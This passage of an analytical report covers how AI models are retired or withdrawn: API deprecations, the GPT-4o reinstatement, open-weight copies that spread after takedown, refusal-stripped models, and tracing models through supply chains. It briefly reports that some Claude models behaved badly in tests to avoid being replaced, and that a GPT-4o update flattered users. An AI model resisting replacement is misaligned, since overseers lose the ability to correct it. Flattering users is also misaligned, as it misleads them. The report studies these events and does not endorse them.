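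Firm retirement dates may also cause more of a rush than movable ones. In the week after Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1 were retired, programmers made about 25 times as many changes as in an average week beforehand. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google shut down on 1 June 2026, the rate of changes stayed nearly constant before and after the shutdown. Kim links this steady rate to a postponement announced in early March, but Google's log already lists the 1 June date in an entry from 18 February. Kim also acknowledges that the projects may have depended less on that model.

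### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

In April 2026, a month after Kim's study, OpenAI announced the biggest retirement so far. It would shut down a group of older models on 23 October, including GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and the first version of GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts 17 entries on the list, six of them for fine-tuned models. OpenAI told customers in an email, which a developer posted to its forum as *Deprecation notice* (2026), that it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

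OpenAI retired the models on the scheduled date. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that they were no longer available and advised programmers to update any software that still called them. Batista gave no figures for products that had failed, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. If customers behaved as they had after earlier retirements with about six months' notice, most of the projects still using these models had not switched to another model in time.

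The announcement caused confusion. Developers on the forum noticed that it included a model OpenAI had already shut down in March. It also named a model that was staying, so the company had to correct the email. A speech model due to be retired in July disappeared from the published list and later reappeared. Digital Matters found that OpenAI's page still had two sentences from 2023 saying that a deprecation did not affect fine-tuned models, although this deprecation did.

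Customers with fine-tuned models lost the most, because they cannot transfer the extra training to a new model and have to repeat it. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027, which leaves them about ten weeks after the shutdown to start.

One developer on the forum wrote that the list would push them towards Mistral or Chinese models, or others with open weights. Kim's figures suggest that few customers carry out such threats, but those who do will have copies of a model that no company can retire.

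### How GPT-4o came back

Some users resist a retirement because they want that particular model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers the same month. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, and preferred the way GPT-4o conversed.

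On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice, and this time it did not reverse its decision. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also understates demand, because people without a subscription could no longer choose the model.

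Wu, an independent researcher, studied the protest using 61,846 public X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined categories of topics, reasons and demands, then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into them. People wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because they felt they had formed a relationship with it over months of use. They also argued that the newer models were inadequate replacements and that OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. Because Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, the study shows why people objected but not how many users agreed with them.

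Some users also kept access to GPT-4o after February 2026. Business customers could use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still use it through the API. OpenAI shut down the first dated version there on 23 October and plans to shut down the last two on 14 January 2027, more than 17 months after it first removed the model from the app.

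OpenAI retired GPT-4o this slowly despite its concerns about the model's effect on people. It presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less "unhealthy" emotional reliance, and Wu quotes a member of its technical staff who publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not behave as it should have. The company was therefore worried by some of the same attachment that made users fight for the model, and a developer may find that users most want to keep the model it has most reason to withdraw.

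### Withdrawals for safety

OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Nobody had to change any software, because the previous version returned under the same name. GPEI had no similarly quick way to reverse the vaccine switch.

The flattering update was an easy case because OpenAI had a recent version it considered acceptable. If the danger comes from an ability that all of a company's recent models share, going back one version will not remove it.

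A developer can also withdraw a model from only some uses. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a conversation about sensitive or emotional subjects to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This protects people sooner than a full retirement would, without disrupting other uses. But it depends on software recognising the risky conversations. Wu reports that protesters also objected to the unannounced changes of model.

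The companies gave reasons other than safety for the main retirements of 2026. OpenAI cited simplicity and low use, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Those cases offer little guidance on how customers would cope if a developer had to withdraw a popular model in a day. OpenAI's policy allows such a withdrawal under a safety exception. Anthropic's policy promises 60 days' notice and states no exception, though the company would presumably not keep a dangerous model running for two months to honour it.

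Kim's results suggest that a sudden retirement would harm customers less than one might expect. With about 60 days' notice, nearly nine in ten of the changes still came after the shutdown, so the warning made no difference to most of the projects in the study. Giving no notice would have hurt only the remaining tenth or so, though that tenth may include the customers who matter most, such as hospitals, which have the strongest reasons to prepare. During the notice period, anyone who wanted to misuse a dangerous model could have continued to do so.

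Redirecting requests would reduce the damage further, provided the developer had a safer model ready that accepted the same requests. Google's notices show that not every replacement does. Gemini 4 Carbon accepts the same requests as Argon, so programs should keep working, although answers may take longer and cost more. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, differs enough from 2.5 Pro that Google gave programmers a list of things to change.

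### Keeping the weights

A developer can retire a hosted model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting to soften the effects of retirement. Users who value a particular model have to give it up, and researchers can no longer study it or compare it with newer ones. Anthropic also sees a safety risk, because in tests with invented scenarios some Claude models behaved badly to avoid being replaced. A model that expects its developer to preserve it might have less reason to resist. Finally, the company is unsure whether models have interests that retirement could harm, a question it calls model welfare.

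Anthropic gave 189 days' notice, about three times its minimum, before retiring Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. The following month it announced that paying subscribers could still use the model in the Claude app and that programmers could apply for access through the API. Opus 3 had devoted users, as GPT-4o did, and this arrangement let them keep using it without keeping it open to everyone.

Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a retired model back, but not immediately. It would again need computers to run the model, and it retires models because it needs those computers for newer ones. Bringing a model back for a few researchers takes little computing capacity, but restoring it to every former customer could take as much as before. GPEI's reserve of bulk vaccine had a similar weakness.

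Keeping the weights so that a model can return is also risky when the model is dangerous. Someone may steal them, and users may campaign for the model's return, as they did successfully in August 2025. GPEI faced a similar risk of leaks from vaccine factories, but a developer has an easier choice because it can restart a model at any scale from one well-guarded copy of the weights. It can shut down public access completely and still keep that copy for researchers who need to find out what went wrong.

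## Withdrawing a model whose weights have been published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that makes a hosted model easy to retire. Bengio and colleagues write that no one can recall the weights once people can download them. The developer can still make the model harder to find and run, or attract its users to a better one. These measures work best on casual users, but someone who wants to do harm with the model needs only one copy.

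GPEI could cut off the supply of trivalent vaccine, and leftover vials eventually expired. Published weights don't expire, and anyone who has them can share a copy with everyone else.

### How copies spread

Some copies sit on private machines, where nobody can count them. Others are mirrors, identical files uploaded to another account or website. Compressed versions store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Microsoft's larger WizardLM-2 model has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Ollama offers a compressed version, *wizardlm2:8x22b-q2_K*, that takes up 52 gigabytes, or about three bits per weight, and fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

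People retrain a model to make descendants, which keep many of its abilities but have different weights. A website that searches only for exact copies of a withdrawn file will miss both these descendants and compressed versions of the model.

Models derived from a published model can reach more people than the original. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) traced which models were derived from which on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For half of the models that had descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself.

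10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose built-in refusals someone had deliberately removed. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of these models, or about 2.4 per model. About 1,800 of the copies were of one producer's 192 models, and the other models averaged about two copies each. The totals are approximate, because an AI model classified the files and nobody checked its accuracy.

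10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability. That is plausible, but the study did not measure availability before and after a removal. The best evidence on how removal affects availability comes from two models whose developers took them down in 2024.

### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model, on 15 April 2024 and removed it within hours. They explained in a reply on Hugging Face that they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which checks a model for abusive or offensive output, and promised to release the model again soon. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a cloud company that had just begun offering the model, ran its own toxicity test (*Toxicity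 test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*).

The copies stayed in use. By March 2025, Ollama, which distributes models that people run on their own computers, listed 615,700 downloads of WizardLM-2. Another cloud company, Novita AI, still offered it that October. In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, Hugging Face's page *WizardLM 2 8x22B* listed 9,808 downloads of a single re-upload in the previous month.

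These companies may have seen little reason to drop the model, since a missed test doesn't prove that it is dangerous. But a dangerous model could have spread just as fast. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that downloads of several DeepSeek models rose sharply after release and then levelled off, though other models followed different patterns. If a developer discovers a problem a month after release, the period of fastest copying may already be over.

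Runway, a New York company, had a stronger reason to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse images in the data used to train it, and offenders were using such models to make more. Runway removed it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained.

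Within about ten days, another account had put up a mirror. A user called aki0327 got an error on the original page and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Someone replied that the page no longer existed and recommended the mirror, saying it had the same content. The download figures come from IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) and from copies of the mirror's Hugging Face page saved in April and November 2025.

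| Page | Date | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| Runway's original | August 2024, just before removal | Over 6 million |
| Mirror | April 2025 | 3.77 million |
| Mirror | November 2025 | 2.36 million |

Monthly downloads of the mirror in November 2025 were therefore about 60% below those of the original before its removal. The takedown may explain only part of the fall, because the model was already old. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed between one snapshot and the next. Download counts also measure use only roughly. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that automated programs inflate them by fetching the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for years counts once.

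Even if the takedown caused the whole fall, one mirror still had more than two million downloads a month. IEEE Spectrum also found the model on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

### What hosting sites can do

Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main sites significantly hinders many casual users with bad intentions. 10a Labs' data support this indirectly. In mid-2024, developers published about 30 new applications a month that used models without refusals, and by late 2025 they published 140 to 188 a month. The rise began at about the time Ollama made such models easy to install, before the supply of them surged. 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging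 Face. If convenience matters this much, taking a model off the most convenient sites should deter many people.

Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, so hosting sites could remove a large share by acting against a few users. But compressing models is largely automated, so other people could then take over the work.

Users can also move to a more permissive site. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 image models on eight sites, all advertised for purposes that at least one major site restricts, mostly sexual images. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, which indexes models from other sites and publishes no content policy. The original sites had already banned about 12% of the restricted models on CivArchive. The new rules also had little effect on uploads to Civitai itself, which received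 451 new models of this kind in April and 446 in May.

However, CivArchive relies on Hugging Face to store many of the files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. A ban that Civitai and Hugging Face enforced together would therefore cover many more files than one by Civitai alone.

Removing one version of an open-weight model can leave similar versions available. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which its creator had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that it would not refuse to help with cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same creator still offered another GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

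Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems, but a model without refusals also has lawful uses. If the site judges purpose by the label, a creator can keep a model online by giving it a milder name. Some models can help people break into systems. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request.

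### Licences, cloud companies and replacements

Changing the licence does little about copies already made. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable, so people who had the model could lawfully keep using and sharing it. A developer can write a licence that lets it end the right to use a model, but that would influence companies that worry about lawsuits and hardly anyone planning a crime. It can also be unclear who owns a model. Stability AI had paid for the computing power to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Runway released the model, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it as a leak of Stability AI's property, then withdrew the request (Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*).

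Cloud companies can refuse to run a model on their computers. This affects customers who need a very large model or want to serve many users, since few of them own enough hardware. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial services. But the ratings apply to large commercial providers, and Ansari treats locally run models as a gap in coverage. That gap is wide, because 41% of the altered models 10a Labs found have only three to eight billion weights, few enough to run on a laptop or home computer. Cloud companies must also be willing to refuse. DeepInfra still listed Stable Diffusion 1.5 in September 2025, a year after Runway removed it.

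Sometimes a company withdraws an open-weight model from only one of its services. In November 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, after Gemma invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. Google said the model wasn't meant for consumers with factual questions. Developers could still use it through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and people who had downloaded the weights kept them. The removal addressed Google's stated concern, because consumers were more likely to use a website than to run the weights. But Blackburn wrote again that month to complain that Google had not responded meaningfully (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025)).

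If the fault is in the model itself, the developer can publish a warning or a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer can't ensure anyone will install the correction, and anyone who wants the fault can keep the old file.

A better model probably draws away more ordinary users than any ban, because the most popular models change quickly. But it may not draw away people who have built on the old one. Of the 22,135 restricted image models whose starting point Wang and colleagues could identify, 4,812 (22%) descended from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Their data run to May 2026, almost two years after Runway's takedown, though some of these models predate it. A replacement with stronger safeguards also has little appeal for someone who chose the old model because it lacked them.

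### Why weights have no end date

Adobe was able to disable Flash Player, which ran animations, games and videos in web browsers, on computers where it was already installed. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content from running in the player from 12 January 2021 (Adobe, 2021). According to NDTV, earlier releases already contained the block, so users could not avoid it by skipping the last update. They could get around it by installing a much older version, at some risk to security (Vumetric, *It's finally over! Time to uninstall Adobe Flash Player*, 2021).

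The end date worked because Flash Player was a program that could check the date and stop. A file of weights does nothing until a separate program reads it. If a developer added an end date to that program, users could run the same weights with different software.

The developer could instead train the model to refuse requests after a certain date. But a model normally learns the date from its user or the surrounding software, either of which can supply a false one. Users can also train the refusal away. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained six copies of a small model to refuse certain questions, three of them by a method meant to make refusals harder to remove. After eight steps of further training, all six refused at most a fifth of the time.

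### Prevention before release

Since a developer cannot reliably withdraw published weights, it has to look for dangers before publishing them. One method is staged release, which gives access to progressively larger groups. The early stages are safest if the developer hosts the model, because it can still shut the model down. If outsiders receive the weights, even a small trial group can leak them.

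The developer also needs to test the model after altering it as an attacker might. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models, retraining them for harmful purposes, and found that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only the methods of alteration known at the time, and the weights will still be available when better methods appear.

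If testing reveals a dangerous ability, removing it from a finished model is difficult. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tried to make small models forget harmless skills that stood in for dangerous ones. In all five runs of one experiment, they made a model worse at writing programs in Perl without much damage to its other skills. But each time, retraining on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Broader edits tended to damage neighbouring skills. Larger models may behave differently, but the result gives developers little reason to count on a last-minute repair.

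Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining. An attacker can strip out a model's refusals, but this does not give the model knowledge that was left out of its training.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports the scores on a hacking test:

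| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Previous Kimi model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

After the removal, the model failed 19% of tasks, up from 9.5%, but it kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it had gained over its predecessor. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot presumably wanted to preserve. The method may work better where the danger comes from specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen.

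Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During those 12 days, the company could still have kept the weights private. Stokel-Walker reports that by 11 November a Hugging Face user was advertising an "unrestricted" version.

### The case for open release

A developer that withholds a model's weights gives up large benefits. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so many researchers and poorer communities can study or adapt one only if somebody publishes its weights. People can retrain an open-weight model for a neglected language, or run it on their own machines to keep medical or legal records private. More outsiders can also look for its flaws.

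Open weights also protect users from a supplier's decisions. In July 2026, when a commercial model refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in by AI agents, the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). The United States was considering restrictions on open-weight models at the time (Udinmwen, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The episode supports both sides of that debate, since a model that does not refuse helps attackers as well as defenders, and people were soon adapting the next version, GLM-5.3, for attacks.

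Defenders of open release also argue that a power to withdraw models would concentrate control. To recall weights reliably, a government or company would have to inspect or restrict what people run on their own computers. It could then use that power against competitors, or against models whose answers it disliked. The developer of Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, describes safety training as "censorship". Hosting is fairly concentrated too, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives a company that sells AI chips control over decisions about thousands of models.

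This is a strong objection to building a recall device into everyone's computer. It is weaker against a website that declines to host a particular file, because people can publish the file elsewhere, as the users of CivArchive did. It is weakest against a developer that delays publishing its own weights, since that requires no power over anyone else's computer. Delay does hold back the researchers and small companies waiting for the model. But a developer can still publish after waiting six months, whereas Microsoft could not get WizardLM-2 back a few hours after publishing it.

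## Finding old models inside products and institutions

Whoever withdraws a model has to know which companies and hospitals use it before asking them to stop. Monitors of the polio switch could start from health ministries' lists of vaccine stores and clinics, even if these left out some private clinics. No comparable list exists for AI models, and a company may not know which models its suppliers use.

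### Models under other names

Cursor, a program from Anysphere that helps people write software, contains a model called Composer 2. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the connection to Moonshot became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bank whose programmers use Cursor would list "Cursor" among its software, and perhaps "Composer 2", but neither name shows that the underlying model came from Moonshot.

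A clinic might buy a booking system whose maker pays another company for a chatbot, and that company might run a retrained open-weight model on rented computers. Each buyer in this chain deals only with its own supplier.

The Cursor case comes from a report that two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published on 20 November 2026. They examined how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

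Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid nor signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so an investigator could not have found the Chinese models they used by looking at invoices. The committees spent seven months on document requests and briefings to learn about three companies. Even then, DoorDash counted only model families that had cost it at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and a small model could do sensitive work for less than that.

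The chairmen also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. But it is impossible to tell from download counts which products the models ended up in.

### Ways of tracing a model

Some governments keep public registers of how their agencies use AI. A register helps with retiring a model only if each entry names the model and version and someone updates the entry when a supplier changes models. An agency that buys a finished product usually has to rely on the supplier for this information.

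The chairmen therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Such a list would have revealed Moonshot's model in Cursor if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. But someone in the supply chain has to be responsible for the list, and suppliers are already fighting over a similar question.

In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed new contract terms for AI that would require contractors to pass some obligations on to the developers of the models they use. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the objections. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open-weight model may have no dealings with the government and could not meet the terms, which would exclude such models from federal work. Palantir,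 which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control.

Both objections are reasonable against requiring suppliers to guarantee how a model behaves, but they are much weaker against requiring suppliers to name it. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows which file it loaded, and each supplier could pass the name on to its customers without vouching for anything else.

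Companies can also search their own code for model names. The best measurement of this kind of search comes from Kim's study of GitHub, where hand checks confirmed only 62% of the matches as real moves away from a retired model. Kim was looking for moves, so the error rate for finding a model could differ. A search also misses models under new names, names that a program reads from a database, and anything inside a supplier's code.

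The remaining method is to test the product from outside, by sending the same questions many times to the product and to a known copy of the model, then comparing how often each answer appears. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites several recent methods for detecting changes in a hosted model from its answers, but gives no error rates. Recognising an unknown model inside a finished product is probably harder, because the product's maker may have retrained the model or given it hidden instructions. Even an unmodified model can behave differently on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not have.

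Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms if few products contained the model. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 products contain it, and that a test recognises it 95% of the time but also wrongly flags 2% of the other products (the numbers are invented):

correct flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false flags = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Two-thirds of the flagged products would not contain the model. Investigators could use such a test to decide which suppliers to question, but it would be poor grounds for ordering a product off the market.

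The terms of service may also forbid the test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it.

### When the name stays and the model changes

A customer who knows a model's name may still not know which version is running. Many developers offer an alias, a general name that always points to a recent version. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to successive models over ten documented releases in 19 months. A company whose records contain only that name would have to match the date of each request against DeepSeek's release notes to find out which version it had used.

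Abraham and Bucknall call a change *silent* if it affects how a system behaves and the provider does not disclose it. The provider might alter the model itself, its hidden instructions or a safety filter. They scored nine developers on what customers and outsiders can find out:

| What the developer does | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
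| Documents how customers can stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias currently leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Discloses which dated version its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the version they get is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often silent changes happen, but it shows that a customer who wanted a reliable record would often be unable to make one.

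Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A customer who records the hash can later confirm that a version is exactly the same. None of the other 15 companies in the study offered an equivalent.

An inventory also has to record who hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until the following August.

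Like redirection, an alias lets a developer move customers to a safer model in an emergency, but customers may be unable to tell later which version they were using or when it changed. The developer could avoid most of that problem by stating the exact version in each reply and publishing a dated list of changes.

### Would removal take years?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that once Chinese models are established, removing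 them will also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

Their evidence from companies points to a shorter time. DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen write that replacing models "can take months of work".

DoorDash may be unusually quick because it has its own engineers and already knew where its larger models were. A company under investigation also has a reason to say it could leave easily. Suppliers who depend on each other would take longer. If three companies in a chain each need six months, and each can start only when the one below it has finished, the last customer waits a year and a half. A whole country could therefore plausibly take several years, but much of that time would probably go into finding models and waiting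 for suppliers.

Besides the bill of materials, the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models and a national effort to build American open-weight ones. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban.

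Many users had already argued against restrictions in July, when the Trump administration was considering them. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 startups asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they warned would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI itself, signed a separate letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open ones keep customers from depending on one supplier.

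The chairmen concede that no American developer yet offers the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. In the ranking they cite, the best American open-weight model is tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But the startups' forecast comes from the companies that would bear the cost, and DoorDash's answers suggest that switching is often easy. The harm to a small company would come from paying more for the replacement every month. The chairmen's proposed ban is also narrower than the one the startups feared, since most private companies could go on using Chinese models.

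The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* objects that restrictions would make the models opaque to Americans while leaving them available to everyone else. This overstates the effect of a ban limited to federal work and infrastructure, because researchers could still download and test the weights. But any ban gives suppliers a reason to hide where a model came from. Governments would learn more by requiring disclosure before deciding on bans.

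### Bans on DeepSeek

According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, the Pentagon bars its staff and contractors from using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and other US federal agencies have blocked access internally. Cotton wants to extend these bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

No agency appears to have published figures on compliance. An agency can block DeepSeek's website and app on its own network and count the attempts to reach them, but this won't detect a copy of DeepSeek's weights running under another name on a contractor's server, because that copy never contacts DeepSeek. A contractor could break the ban without knowing it if one of its suppliers had built the model into a product.

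*House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found Chinese telecom companies had kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns. This is discouraging for withdrawing AI models, because physical network equipment is easier to locate than a renamed model file. Ansari also lists companies lying about which model they are running as a threat to any system of checks, and finds that current methods work only if the company cooperates.

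### Decisions that nobody can re-run

Some people need an old model for a good reason. Suppose a lender used a model to screen loan applications, and a rejected applicant complains two years later. An investigator can read the records of the decision, but testing for discrimination may require running the same model again with one fact in the application changed, to see whether the answer changes.

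By then the model is often no longer available. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report on 22 models retired by three companies. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, and 17 of them lasted less than two years. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not require anyone to keep the model itself available.

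The replacement model is a poor stand-in. Siddiqui had given four models the same 50 cases to approve or decline, three times each. Ku then paired the two older models, both versions of Meta's Llama, with the replacements that their host, Groq, recommends:

| Older model and replacement | Approved by older model | Approved by replacement | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → GPT-OSS 120B | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 19 (38%) |
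| Llama 3.1 8B → GPT-OSS 20B | 49 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 32 (64%) |

Chance variation explains little of this, because asking the same model again rarely changed its decision. The second pair is less informative, since a model that approves almost everything is hardly screening. Siddiqui also ran the newer models with different settings, including a much higher limit on answer length, which may account for some of the reversals. With only 50 cases, the true rate behind the 38% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The results still give an auditor good reason not to assume a replacement would have made the same decisions.

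Researchers have the same problem when they try to repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has retired. Open weights make this easier because anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere, as with the two Llama models that Groq lists as deprecated. If a model is available only through its developer, the developer could give auditors restricted access after retirement, or auditors could run their tests during the notice period. Either way, they would also need the original settings and hidden instructions.

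### Why users hold out, and what has moved them

Cost is the most obvious reason to keep an old model. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities always put a lower initial price ahead of security. The rural phone companies that bought Huawei equipment fit that description, but some may have had few affordable alternatives.

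Other users have to retest their product before changing the model. Ku and Siddiqui's results suggest that this caution is justified. If a replacement might reverse a third of a system's decisions, a hospital or a bank should not install it immediately, and a regulator may insist on a new approval. Many small organisations also have nobody assigned to track model retirements.

Many projects in Kim's study moved only when the shutdown itself prompted them to, and Adobe likewise made Flash Player stop working on a set date. A company with its own copy of a model's weights can keep running the model after a deadline passes, so a written deadline alone gives it little reason to hurry.

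Paying for replacements can help these users, but it has limits. The Huawei programme paid to exchange equipment, whereas a company that gives up a free model may face higher running costs for years. A one-off grant would suit a hospital that needs to retest its software better than a startup that depends on a model being cheap to run.

Offering help can also improve the inventory. India's two-for-one exchange gave private clinics a reason to hand in old polio vaccine. A government could similarly offer free testing or a temporary waiver to any organisation that declares an old model by a certain date. The chairmen's waiver process might encourage organisations to declare old models if they could expect fair treatment, but a very narrow process would discourage them.

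## Ordering a withdrawal across companies and countries

A government that has traced a dangerous AI model still needs the legal power to have it removed, and that power normally ends at its border. The European Union has the most explicit law on the subject, but it covers only 27 countries. No international body can order a model withdrawn worldwide.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes two ways of removing an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines *withdrawal* as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and *recall* as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. In the polio switch, cutting off the vaccine supply corresponds to withdrawal, and searching refrigerators for leftover vials corresponds to recall.

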